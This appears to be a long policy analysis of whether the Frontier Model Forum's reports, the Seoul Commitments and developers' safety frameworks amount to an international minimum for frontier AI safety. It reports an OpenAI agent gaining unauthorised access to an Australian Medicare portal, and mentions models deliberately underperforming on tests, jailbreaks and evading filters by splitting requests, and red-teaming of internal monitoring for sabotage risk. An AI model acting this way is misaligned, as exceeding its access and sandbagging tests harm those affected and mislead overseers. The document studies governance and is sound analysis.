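# The Frontier Model Forum and industry technical standards as an international minimum for frontier AI

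## What would make an industry standard an international minimum?

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 to work on the safety of the most capable AI models. Since then, the four companies and at least a dozen others in North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, to set out in advance which results would be unacceptable, and to publish how they would respond to such results. The promises are similar, though no treaty requires them. Do they already amount to an international minimum level of safety for frontier AI?

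An international minimum is a level of safety practice that every frontier developer meets, whatever country it is in. A rule that nine in ten developers follow may be a good common practice, but it is not a minimum, because the tenth developer's model may be the one that does the damage.

### The basic terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Laws usually identify these companies by their revenue and the computing power they use in training. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, use capability instead. Their text, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The Oxford Martin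 AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) defines it as highly capable AI that could pose severe risks to public safety. Over time, the two definitions come to cover different models. A model that could help someone build a weapon last year can still do so this year, but it may no longer count as frontier AI under the Seoul wording if better models have overtaken it.

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for, which results trigger action, and what it then does. The Frontier Model Forum lists five usual parts: a process for identifying risks, thresholds, assessments against those thresholds, safeguards, and internal governance to see that the company carries out the other four. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reports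 that such policies also set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards fall short.

What a framework requires of a developer depends mostly on its capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. For example, it might describe a model that gives a person with basic scientific training real help in making a pathogen. If tests show that a model has reached that level, the developer must tighten security around the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief could copy and run) or improve the filters on what the model will answer. If the description is loose or the test is poor, the developer may not have to add any safeguards.

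### Reports, standards and laws

Rules for frontier AI developers differ in how binding they are. Most of the Forum's publications are best-practice reports, which describe what leading companies do, and nobody certifies that anyone follows them. A consensus standard is a technical specification that a recognised standards body adopts under formal rules of participation and voting. A law binds companies whether or not they agree to it, and a regulator or court can punish a breach. A voluntary standard can also become a legal obligation if a government cites it in legislation.

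Whether the Forum's reports count as international standards depends on the definition, and Roberts and Ziosi report in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that there is no agreed one. They present two. The narrower, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, is a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules or guidelines for common and repeated use. The Forum's reports do not meet this definition, however many companies follow them. The wider definition, from the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli (2011), covers "rules established by expert bodies" that prescribe, "de jure or de facto" (by law, or in practice without legal force), the quality or performance of a practice, procedure or product. A company consortium can make international standards in this sense.

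Roberts and Ziosi adopt the narrower definition because the wider one covers too many kinds of document for a focused study. The wider definition is more useful for judging whether a standard is an international minimum, because that depends on how developers behave rather than on which body held the vote. But a document is a de facto standard only if developers follow it in practice.

### Why a minimum matters

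If one country requires careful testing and its neighbour requires none, a developer can move its training runs or its legal seat to the neighbour. Perhaps more often, it can stay and ask its own government for the neighbour's terms, arguing that strict rules will lose the market to foreign rivals. Either way, the lax country sets the level for the strict one. Roberts and Ziosi warn of a similar practice, "forum shopping", in which states and companies choose the rule-making body that suits them best.

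Strict rules in one jurisdiction can also raise standards elsewhere. In the Brussels Effect, companies follow European Union rules even where they operate outside the bloc, which gives some reason to doubt that the laxest rules always prevail. But the effect depends on a company wanting access to the European market, and a developer with enough customers elsewhere may decide to do without it.

Frontier AI can also cause harm outside the country where it is developed. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on computers independently) gained unauthorised access to the Australian portal for Medicare statistics, according to the *AI Round-Up* (2026) by the London law firm Fladgate. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the intrusion in September. In November, his government announced that it would legislate mandatory protections for every frontier AI company that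 wants to operate in Australia. The appeal of such a law is understandable, but its reach is limited because an agent from a company that sells nothing in Australia can still access an Australian server.

### From the Forum to the Paris Call

- July 2023: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum.
- November 2023: at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release.
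- 21 May 2024: the British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul Commitments, with sixteen companies as signatories.
- February 2025: the deadline for publishing frameworks fell at the next summit, in France. Shortly before it the British government added further signatories, as the revision note to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records.
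- December 2025: *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve developers, at a time when legislators had begun to make use of such documents.
- September 2026: OpenAI said that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026); the three hope to launch it by early 2027.
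- 9 November 2026: a group of governments and AI companies signed a declaration that the French presidency published as the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).
- 10 November 2026: Australia announced its plan for mandatory protections.

### What the Seoul Commitments ask

The Seoul Commitments come closest of all these texts to a common rulebook. Nine of the sixteen first signatories were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. All sixteen committed to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the French summit and to follow eight numbered paragraphs.

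The first five commitments concern risk. A signatory assesses the risks of its models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training (I). It sets thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", explains how it chose them, and gives examples (II). It describes the safeguards that will keep risk within those thresholds (III) and the steps it will take if a model reaches them (IV). Commitment IV includes the strongest promise in the document, that the company will not develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold. The signatory also keeps investing in its ability to do all this, and takes account of "emerging best practice, international standards, and science" (V).

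The remaining commitments concern accountability and openness. The company assigns roles and resources to the work (VI). It reports publicly on how it is carrying out the commitments, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit (VII). It shares the withheld details with trusted parties such as its home government, again "as appropriate" (VII). It also explains how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing its risks and conduct (VIII).

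Under the Commitments, then, each company sets thresholds and chooses how strict they are. Governments and other trusted parties may contribute, but nothing in the text requires one signatory's threshold to be as strict as another's. The opening lines also allow a company to change its approach if it says so publicly and gives reasons. Paragraph V refers to best practice, much of which the same companies write through the Forum. Their involvement is legitimate, since the people who do technical work usually know most about it, but it also lets them raise or lower what is expected of them.

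The disagreement was already clear on the day the Commitments were announced. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Prime Minister Rishi Sunak spoke of "a precedent for global standards on AI safety", and Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, thought the Commitments established that the major companies agree on basic safety standards. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also welcomed them, but said other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them.

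### Five tests

Whether Sunak's precedent amounts to a minimum depends on what it requires, what consequences follow from departing from it, how widely it applies, whether the companies adhere to it, and how stable it is.

The content of a standard must be specific enough for an outsider to recognise a violation. The promise to publish a framework by a given summit meets this test because anyone can look for the document. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of what companies have published, shows that as of March 2025 IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published one only for AI that runs on its devices. Outsiders cannot check whether risks have been "adequately mitigated", because the Commitments provide no measure of adequacy, and a company that releases a dangerous model can reply that it judged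 its safeguards adequate. The companies' frameworks have the same problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found their commitments so vague that readers would struggle to determine whether a company had kept them. Stricter drafting looks possible, because a company that copied every leading practice of its peers would score 54% on that study's scale, three times the median.

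One test of a standard is what a developer loses by ignoring it. Railway gauge passes this test without inspectors, because a firm that lays track to its own gauge gets a line that nobody else's trains can run on. Safety standards don't enforce themselves in this way, because a developer who skips a test saves time and money while much of the harm falls on other people. Roberts and Ziosi argue that such standards therefore typically need regulatory, reputational or commercial pressure. The fifty standards experts they interviewed described low adoption of international AI standards, though the case study was fairness in language models, so the finding may not fully apply to catastrophic risk.

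The Paris Call fails this test as it stands. The developers that signed it commit to disclose known risks and to build mechanisms for shutting their models down, but BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that it is not yet clear how this will be enforced. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA complained about the declaration's lack of enforcement power. A company that broke its word would presumably suffer some embarrassment, but that is hard to measure and may not deter a firm under commercial pressure. Australia's plan would do better, since it includes a regulator and "significant penalties". But the government has published no draft law, no starting date and no threshold for which companies it would cover, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections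 For Frontier AI* (2026).

The coverage test is whether the rule reaches every developer that matters, and no text has fully passed it. The Seoul Commitments came closest, with signatories from the United States, China, the United Arab Emirates, South Korea, Canada and France, although Zhipu.ai was the only Chinese company among the first sixteen. The Paris Call plainly fails. Accounts of who signed it differ. BetaKit counted six countries and ten companies, while the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names nine of each, with Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom among the countries. Neither account includes the American or Chinese government, Google or Meta, and the Dutch list contains no Chinese developer. The level required of signatories may also differ from country to country, because they promise to comply with safety standards "established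 or recognized by competent national authorities", a clause that has no effect where an authority has recognised none.

Adherence means whether companies do what they say, and the record is mixed. When the Frontier Model Forum introduced its series of technical reports, it could list twelve published frameworks. Ten came from the sixteen original Seoul signatories, so those ten had kept at least their promise to publish. But nearly six months after the agreement at Bletchley Park, three of the four developers had yet to give the British AI Safety Institute the access they had agreed to, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Adherence also means little where content is poor, because no one can show that a company has broken a vague promise.

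The last test is stability, meaning that the standard holds even when a rival adopts a lower one. A framework with a competitor clause fails this test because the clause lets a developer relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them. One careless company can then release all the others from their promises. Paragraph IV of the Seoul Commitments contains no such exception, so it passes on paper. Whether it would hold in practice is harder to judge. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model over safety concerns. That month, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed with the heads of four other laboratories, arguing that developers have enough reason to move safely without coordination. OpenAI therefore held back without the agreement of every rival. This is a single, very recent case, and the harder test would come if a competitor released a comparable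 model and took OpenAI's customers.

Companies might try to avoid that trial by agreeing to hold back together, but competition law is an obstacle. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that laboratories can coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests because such coordination could entrench the few companies already at the frontier.

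## What does the Frontier Model Forum specify?

Part of the Frontier Model Forum's job is to work out what the companies' safety promises mean in practice. By July 2026 it had published five technical reports and eighteen shorter issue briefs, on subjects from thresholds to computer security. If the leading developers share a specific minimum standard, these documents are the obvious place to look for it.

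### Members, money and powers

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, at the time of the Seoul summit. These six American companies each had a seat on the board in December 2025, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). The news on the Forum's *Publications* page, which runs to July 2026, lists no later members.

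The Frontier Model Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the American tax category for business associations. Its *Our mission* page lists three mandates: to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of AI safety, and to help companies, governments and others share information. Members' fees fund the Forum, and an operating board of members' representatives oversees its executive director, Chris Meserole. Four of the six board members in the annual report hold posts in policy or public affairs. Operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, which pays for a small secretariat but could hardly cover inspections of the members' models.

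An advisory board was supposed to give outsiders a voice in the Frontier Model Forum. In the founding announcement, reproduced on the Forum's *Our purpose* page, the companies said they would set up the board with people from varied backgrounds. A 2024 version of the *Our mission* page still included a promise of a global advisory board, but by September 2026 the page no longer mentioned one.

The Frontier Model Forum's conditions for admission are the closest thing it has to binding rules. Its *Membership* page, in a copy from 2024, requires a company to show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. Here, a frontier model is one that outperforms all models that have been in wide use for at least twelve months. The company must also publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks, publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, support outside research, and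 commit to three years of funding. Anyone can check whether a company has published guidelines. It must also give the Forum evidence of safety reviews that "may lead to the delay or suspension" of a release, but outsiders don't see that evidence, and the criteria don't describe what should cause a delay.

These are conditions for joining. The Forum's published accounts of its governance don't mention inspections of existing members, fines or a procedure for expulsion. Based on those accounts, a company could ignore every technical report and remain a member in good standing.

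### The technical reports

The Forum aims to standardize safety practices as well as describe them. It lists "standardized evaluation protocols and reporting requirements" among its aims on the page for its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream*. When it introduced the technical reports in April 2025, it argued that a common approach would create consistent expectations of what counts as adequate safety and let outsiders compare companies' assurances. It also acknowledged "significant variation" in how companies implemented their frameworks.

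*Frontier Capability Assessments* came out that month. A capability assessment is a procedure for finding out whether a model has abilities that could increase severe risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three common methods:

- A relative capability assessment compares a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model does consistently worse on the relevant benchmarks (standardised tests), the developer infers that it is no more dangerous. The work takes days.
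- A bottleneck assessment starts from a step at which would-be attackers usually fail, such as laboratory technique, and tests whether the model can get them past it. This takes between a few days and a couple of weeks, or longer if the results are worrying.
- A threat simulation assessment has people, or the model alone, carry out a harmless imitation of much of an attack. It gives the most direct evidence and costs the most, and the Forum doubts that developers can run one for every model.

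The Forum's most concrete advice is about measurement. Developers should check that the test questions did not leak into the training data, and establish whether a low score reflects inability, refusal to answer or deliberate underperformance. For bottleneck assessments, good practice includes testing a version of the model with fewer refusals, because even attackers with modest resources can often get round them. It also includes leaving a margin for techniques that users will discover after release. An auditor with access to the company could verify all of this. But the Forum presents these steps as "common good practices" and leaves developers much discretion. They may set a level of training compute below which they skip the assessment, and the Forum gives no figure. They may choose whether to write down their methods in advance. Where early results suggest minimal risk, they may begin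 some deployments before the testing ends. The Forum also accepts that "any methodology that rigorously links evidence to safety conclusions may be equally valid".

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025) discusses which risks deserve this treatment. The Forum looks for four features: the model adds to the risk from existing tools, the harm could be severe and widespread, there is a credible route to that harm, and the harm could be sudden or irreversible. It gives economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars as an example of sufficient scale, but notes that developers have no standard quantitative definition. Three areas qualify: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and dangerous autonomous behaviour by the models themselves. The Forum claims only that every member's framework covers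 "two or more" of these areas.

The report also distinguishes two kinds of threshold. An enabling capability threshold is the ordinary capability threshold, which triggers closer assessment and stronger protection. An acceptable deployment threshold then determines whether the safeguards are good enough for release or further training. The distinction is useful because it separates a model's capabilities from what users can get it to do with safeguards in place.

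Members disagree about which baseline should represent the world without the new model. A developer can compare the model with what existed at a fixed past date, such as 2023, or with everything available on the day of release. The second method allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose developers disregard any increase in risk below 10%, and each of ten successive models adds 5% to the risk that existed before it. No model reaches the 10% threshold, but together they raise the risk by 63%. A fixed baseline avoids this, but the Forum warns that it could put a careful developer at a disadvantage to less careful rivals, and that companies may be unable to maintain it without industry-wide or international standards.

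That is an awkward argument for an industry standards project to make, because the Forum could help write the missing standard. Instead it records the six members' different approaches, some of which include competitor clauses, and calls the matter an open question. As one possible solution, it suggests that developers stay at least as strict as the current ecosystem baseline and share enough information for others to do the same. This would stop one company from undercutting the rest, but it would not stop them all from becoming laxer together.

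The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), also from June, sorts safeguards into five types. Developers can limit what a model knows, train it to behave well, detect and block misuse, restrict who has access, and help governments and others defend themselves. The Forum acknowledges that these safeguards have limits. For instance, a few dozen harmful training examples can sometimes undo a model's training to refuse. The Forum advises developers to use several layers of protection and to test them separately and together. It notes that many developers give their testers at least as much access as a real attacker would have. But it sets no level of protection that the layers must reach, and it lists "target levels of residual risk" among the things that vary between developers.

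Two further reports have followed, on third-party assessments in August 2025 and on managing advanced cyber risks in February 2026.

### Following one risk through the documents

The Forum has published more on the risk that a model could help someone make a biological weapon than on any other risk. If its documents contain a common requirement anywhere, it should be for how developers assess this risk.

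The developer begins with a threat model, which describes who might attempt an attack, by what route, and where the AI would help. The taxonomy report suggests working backwards from a catastrophe or forwards from the model's abilities, using expert surveys, workshops and tabletop exercises. An outsider can check whether a company's framework covers biological weapons at all, but the developer chooses which attackers and routes to consider.

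The members have come closest to a common rule on the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) finds that all six members' frameworks contain slight variations on one idea, which it calls "non-expert uplift". A model reaches the threshold when it significantly helps people with limited scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they have. An outsider can confirm that a framework contains such a threshold, and the brief prints the members' wordings together.

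It is much harder to establish whether a given model has crossed the threshold. Every member qualifies the uplift with a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material". The Forum concedes that developers "must still exercise judgment" about what this means, and that the subjectivity may complicate comparisons between companies. The baselines also differ. One framework measures uplift against online resources from 2023, another against the tools of 2021, and others against whatever is publicly available now. The Forum recommends using the threshold mainly to decide on further assessment or safeguards, so reaching it does not by itself stop a release.

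The developer tests the model for abilities that would remove known obstacles. The Forum lists five: generating or judging ideas for biological threats, helping to acquire materials, helping to design a weapon, helping to release it, and carrying out biological research autonomously. One available test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, many of them hard to answer from a textbook. The research group SecureBio developed it with a grant from the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million pool that the Forum's founders and several philanthropies set up and the Forum now manages.

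The assessment report suggests expert performance as one natural reference point for interpreting the score, since the obstacle probably remains if a novice using the model does far worse than a specialist. An outsider could check that comparison if the company published it. But the comparison can rule out danger only while models fall short of experts. Once models match experts, the developer needs other evidence, and the most direct source is a simulation. The Forum describes best practices for such simulations as still emerging.

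Such a simulation might involve a hundred novices, half with the model and half with ordinary internet resources. If ten succeed with the model and five without it, the success rate doubles from 10% to 20%, but the Forum gives no figure for judging whether that is significant uplift. In groups this small, the gap could easily be due to chance, so the result may depend on the sample size the developer chooses. The Forum recommends sufficient samples and cumulative evidence from several evaluations, but says the precise combination needed to settle the matter remains unclear.

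*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a July 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, warns that combining AI agents with specialised biological software may create dangerous abilities that do not show up when developers evaluate either one alone. A model that passed its tests in 2025 may therefore need new ones, but the older reports do not specify when.

If the developer decides its model has reached the threshold, it must choose safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) marks which techniques appear in every member's framework, which appear in only some, and which are experimental or proposed. The results for three of its categories are as follows.

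| Purpose | In all members' frameworks | In some | Experimental or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit what the model knows | None | Filtering dangerous material out of training data; making the model unlearn it (also experimental) | Building narrow specialist models; teaching the model false information about dangerous procedures |
| Shape how it responds | Training on examples of refusal; training on human ratings of its answers | Training on feedback from other AI systems | Training against deliberate attempts to trick it |
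| Monitor how people use it | Automated checks on questions and answers | Purpose-built classifiers; watching for suspicious patterns over time | Restricting sensitive topics to verified users; covertly slowing or degrading answers |

So the shared safeguards are training the model to refuse dangerous requests and automatically checking its inputs and outputs. But further training can undo the refusals, and a user can evade the checks by splitting a dangerous request into harmless-looking parts or spreading it over several accounts. An outsider can verify that a framework mentions these safeguards, but the developer decides how strong they must be and what to add to them. The Forum describes its list as "not intended to be prescriptive" and observes that the frameworks do not specify which techniques suit biological risks.

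The last decision is whether the remaining risk is low enough for release. The mitigations report lists possible methods for assessing this, including bug bounties, outside attackers and mathematical models of residual risk, but the developer decides how much risk is acceptable. Outsiders may not see the evidence either. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* gives members' preliminary view that some results should be public, some should be shared only with trusted experts, and some should stay internal. There is good reason to withhold some results, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could help an attacker, but the public often has to trust the company's conclusion about the most serious risks as a result.

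### Sharing information

Members can now share with each other some of the information they withhold from the public. All of them signed an information-sharing agreement, which the Frontier Model Forum made public in March 2025 in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers three kinds of information. Vulnerabilities are flaws that let someone defeat a model's safeguards, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse). Threats are attempts to gain access to models or tamper with them, including details of who is behind the attempts. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as in weapons development or cyberattacks.

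Sharing is voluntary and limited to member firms, and its purpose is to manage major risks to national security and public safety. The Forum spent about a year working with the companies' experts and lawyers to define the scope and legal protections. It also tried out briefings on members' publications, alerting researchers at other firms to jailbreaks published by Anthropic and misuse reports from OpenAI.

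In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information of all three kinds, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts with both legitimate and dangerous uses in biology and cybersecurity. It says the arrangement protects intellectual property and complies with antitrust law. This suggests that competition law leaves room for at least this form of cooperation, though sharing information is a more limited step than agreeing to delay a product.

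The update doesn't give the number of exchanges, describe a case in which one company's warning led another to fix something, or disclose whether any member held back information that the others needed. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the agreement works well. The Forum planned a trial with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. In June 2026, the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page still listed the original three categories and no new participants.

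Governments remain outside the agreement, although the founders wanted the Forum to help companies share information with them. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) discusses voluntary briefings in which a developer might tell an agency about a new capability or early findings from its own testing. It calls for clearer legal frameworks and protections to encourage these briefings. The request is reasonable because a company that fears a lawsuit will be slow to report bad news, but when briefings are voluntary, the company still chooses what to tell the government.

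### Advice to governments

The Forum says that it does not lobby. It does answer when American officials ask for comments, and its publications list includes five such responses:

- September 2024: guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, on managing the misuse of powerful models.
- December 2024: questions from the US AI Safety Institute about chemical and biological models.
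- March 2025: the government's request for ideas for an AI Action Plan.
- September 2025: NIST's outline of a draft standard for testing and evaluating AI.
- March 2026: questions about the security of AI agents from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed institute.

In June 2026 the Forum also testified before a House of Representatives subcommittee on cybersecurity, at a hearing on AI security. It had joined the US AI Safety Institute's consortium as a founding member in February 2024.

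The Forum and NIST influence each other's work. The Forum commented on NIST's misuse guidance in September 2024, and seven months later it cited the same guidance as a source for its own report on capability assessments. Each document can then add to the other's authority. Technical consensus often forms this way, and officials benefit from hearing from people who have run the tests. But agreement between the two organizations is weaker evidence than it looks, because they did not reach their views independently.

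The Forum has a thin record of formal engagement with governments outside the US for a body whose work might become an international minimum. All five comments went to the US government, and the Forum's list of publications contains no formal submission to the European Union or any other foreign authority. The Forum held an event on harmonising frameworks alongside the February 2025 summit in Paris, with global alignment of standards on the agenda.

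### Common words and common rules

On the content test, the Forum's documents supply common vocabulary better than common rules. A regulator in any country could now ask a developer for its enabling capability thresholds or bottleneck assessments and expect to be understood. On biological weapons, the members also share the outline of a threshold and two basic safeguards. These are real achievements that a binding standard would need. But the reports only describe what members' frameworks contain and don't require members to keep those contents. The few requirements are in the admission criteria, and the easiest to check is that a member publish some guidelines.

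The Forum could require members to finish their assessments before release, keep the assessors separate from the team building the model, and state publicly whether a threshold had been reached. Its reports mention versions of these practices, usually as things that developers typically do or may choose to do. The usual defence for not setting fixed rules is that the science is too young. This is persuasive for test scores, because benchmarks go out of date quickly and a badly chosen number could give false comfort for years. It is much less persuasive for these procedures, because the Forum could require them without knowing exactly how much uplift is too much.

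The gap matters most when a result is worrying. Suppose two members run the novice experiment described above and both find that their model doubles the success rate. Without breaking any Forum rule, one could declare that its model has reached the threshold and add safeguards, while the other could call the uplift insignificant and release its model unchanged.

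## How far have developers' safety frameworks converged?

The Forum leaves the hard decisions to its members, so any shared minimum would have to come from the companies' own frameworks. Those frameworks look similar. Nearly all cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, most set capability thresholds, and all promise some safeguards. But companies can use the same headings and still require different things of themselves. These differences appear when one applies several frameworks to the same model.

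### What twelve frameworks have in common

When METR first compared the frameworks in August 2024, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published detailed ones. The December 2025 edition covers twelve companies. METR records which of nine elements each company's framework includes.

| Element | Companies that include it | Companies that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | None |
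| Accountability | 12 | None |
| A policy for updates | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Testing for full capability | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

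Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 include all nine elements, while Cohere includes four. A minimum based on the three elements that all twelve companies include would require very little, because those three are also the easiest to satisfy. A company needs some safeguards, an intention to have some oversight, and a plan to revise the document, even if the revisions could make it weaker.

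Testing for full capability is the least common element and may be the most important. It means trying as hard as a determined user would to bring out everything a model can do. If a developer doesn't try, the model may score below a threshold it has actually passed, and none of the promised safeguards will follow. xAI relies on numerical benchmarks more than most developers, which makes its thresholds look precise. That precision is of little use if its tests underestimate the model, and METR does not list xAI among the companies that commit to full-capability testing.

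The companies agree more about which dangers matter. Eleven of the twelve frameworks cover chemical or biological weapons, and eleven cover cyberattacks in some form. Six cover AI that automates AI research. Beyond these, the lists diverge. Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA include manipulation. OpenAI explained in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it handles manipulation outside its framework. Cohere's list includes malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, which are serious harms but mostly not the catastrophes that the other frameworks address.

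METR records whether an element is present but does not grade it, so a vague sentence about outside oversight counts the same as a detailed procedure. The comparison also predates new versions of the Anthropic and Google DeepMind frameworks, so the current texts should be read directly.

### Three current frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* are the three oldest frameworks and still the most detailed. For Google DeepMind, the table gives the risk domains and threshold wording of version 3.0, which METR reproduces, and the main changes of April 2026. The entry on who decides is less certain than the rest because it comes from a secondary summary, ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*.

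| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 with 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk domains | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment |
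| Threshold for a known biological weapon | Ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools of 2021 | Uplift to "low to medium resourced actors" that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
| What crossing it triggers | Maintain or improve current filters, access controls and security | Stronger security, and safeguards against misuse before outside release | A safety case before wide release; security against insiders and well-resourced criminals |
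| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and a trust | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal group; a board committee oversees them | An internal governance body |
| Outside review | Compulsory only for some reports on the most capable models; a yearly check on procedure | Outside experts contribute to risk assessment "where appropriate" | An intention to have external oversight, by METR's count |

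A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

Insiders make the final decision at all three companies. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the leadership can reject its advice. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose, they need explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the board.

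Anthropic has the most detailed rules on outside review, but they make it compulsory only when a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the risk report omits important information. The trust can also ask for a review. A model's ability to help with biological weapons does not trigger one by itself. In practice, Anthropic has allowed outside review before its policy required it. METR reviewed its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. This reflects well on Anthropic's conduct, but a competitor that adopted the same policy would not have to do the same.

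### The same model under different frameworks

A hypothetical model helps novices make a known biological weapon. In a controlled trial, people with undergraduate science degrees complete the main steps far more often with the model than similar people do with the internet alone. Experts learn nothing new from it, and it can't run a laboratory by itself.

Under Anthropic's framework, the model probably crosses the threshold for "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons, but it does not reach the next threshold, for novel weapons. If it crosses the non-novel threshold, Anthropic must keep or improve the protections it calls ASL-3, which include automated filters, bug bounties and restrictions on who can use the model without filters. Anthropic already runs such protections, so it may not need to add anything for this release.

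At OpenAI, the model reaches "High" in the biological and chemical category. OpenAI must apply its High security standard, and it must have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model to outsiders. It doesn't have to stop development. The next level, "Critical", covers helping experts create a highly dangerous novel threat.

Google DeepMind's result is harder to predict. The relevant level, "CBRN uplift level 1", depends on the attackers' resources and on how much expected harm the model adds compared with a world without generative AI. If an attack would kill 10,000 people and the model raises its yearly probability from 0.1% to 0.2%, the model adds ten expected deaths a year. The definition gives no threshold for whether that is "severe". If the company decides that it is, then according to ConductAtlas the model needs an approved safety case before wide release.

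Google DeepMind may also act before the model reaches that level. In an April 2026 addition to its announcement of version 3, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the changes, these lower levels trigger proportionate assessment and safeguards once a risk is significant. Neither of the other two frameworks has quite the same early step for biological weapons.

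So the three companies would probably all treat this model as dangerous, and users might notice much the same filters on each company's version. The frameworks have converged to that extent, but small changes to the example can lead the companies to different decisions.

Suppose a weapon could kill five thousand people. It would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic could reasonably decide that the same weapon falls below its threshold, which requires "serious potential for catastrophic damages", because the company generally uses "catastrophic" for harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems.

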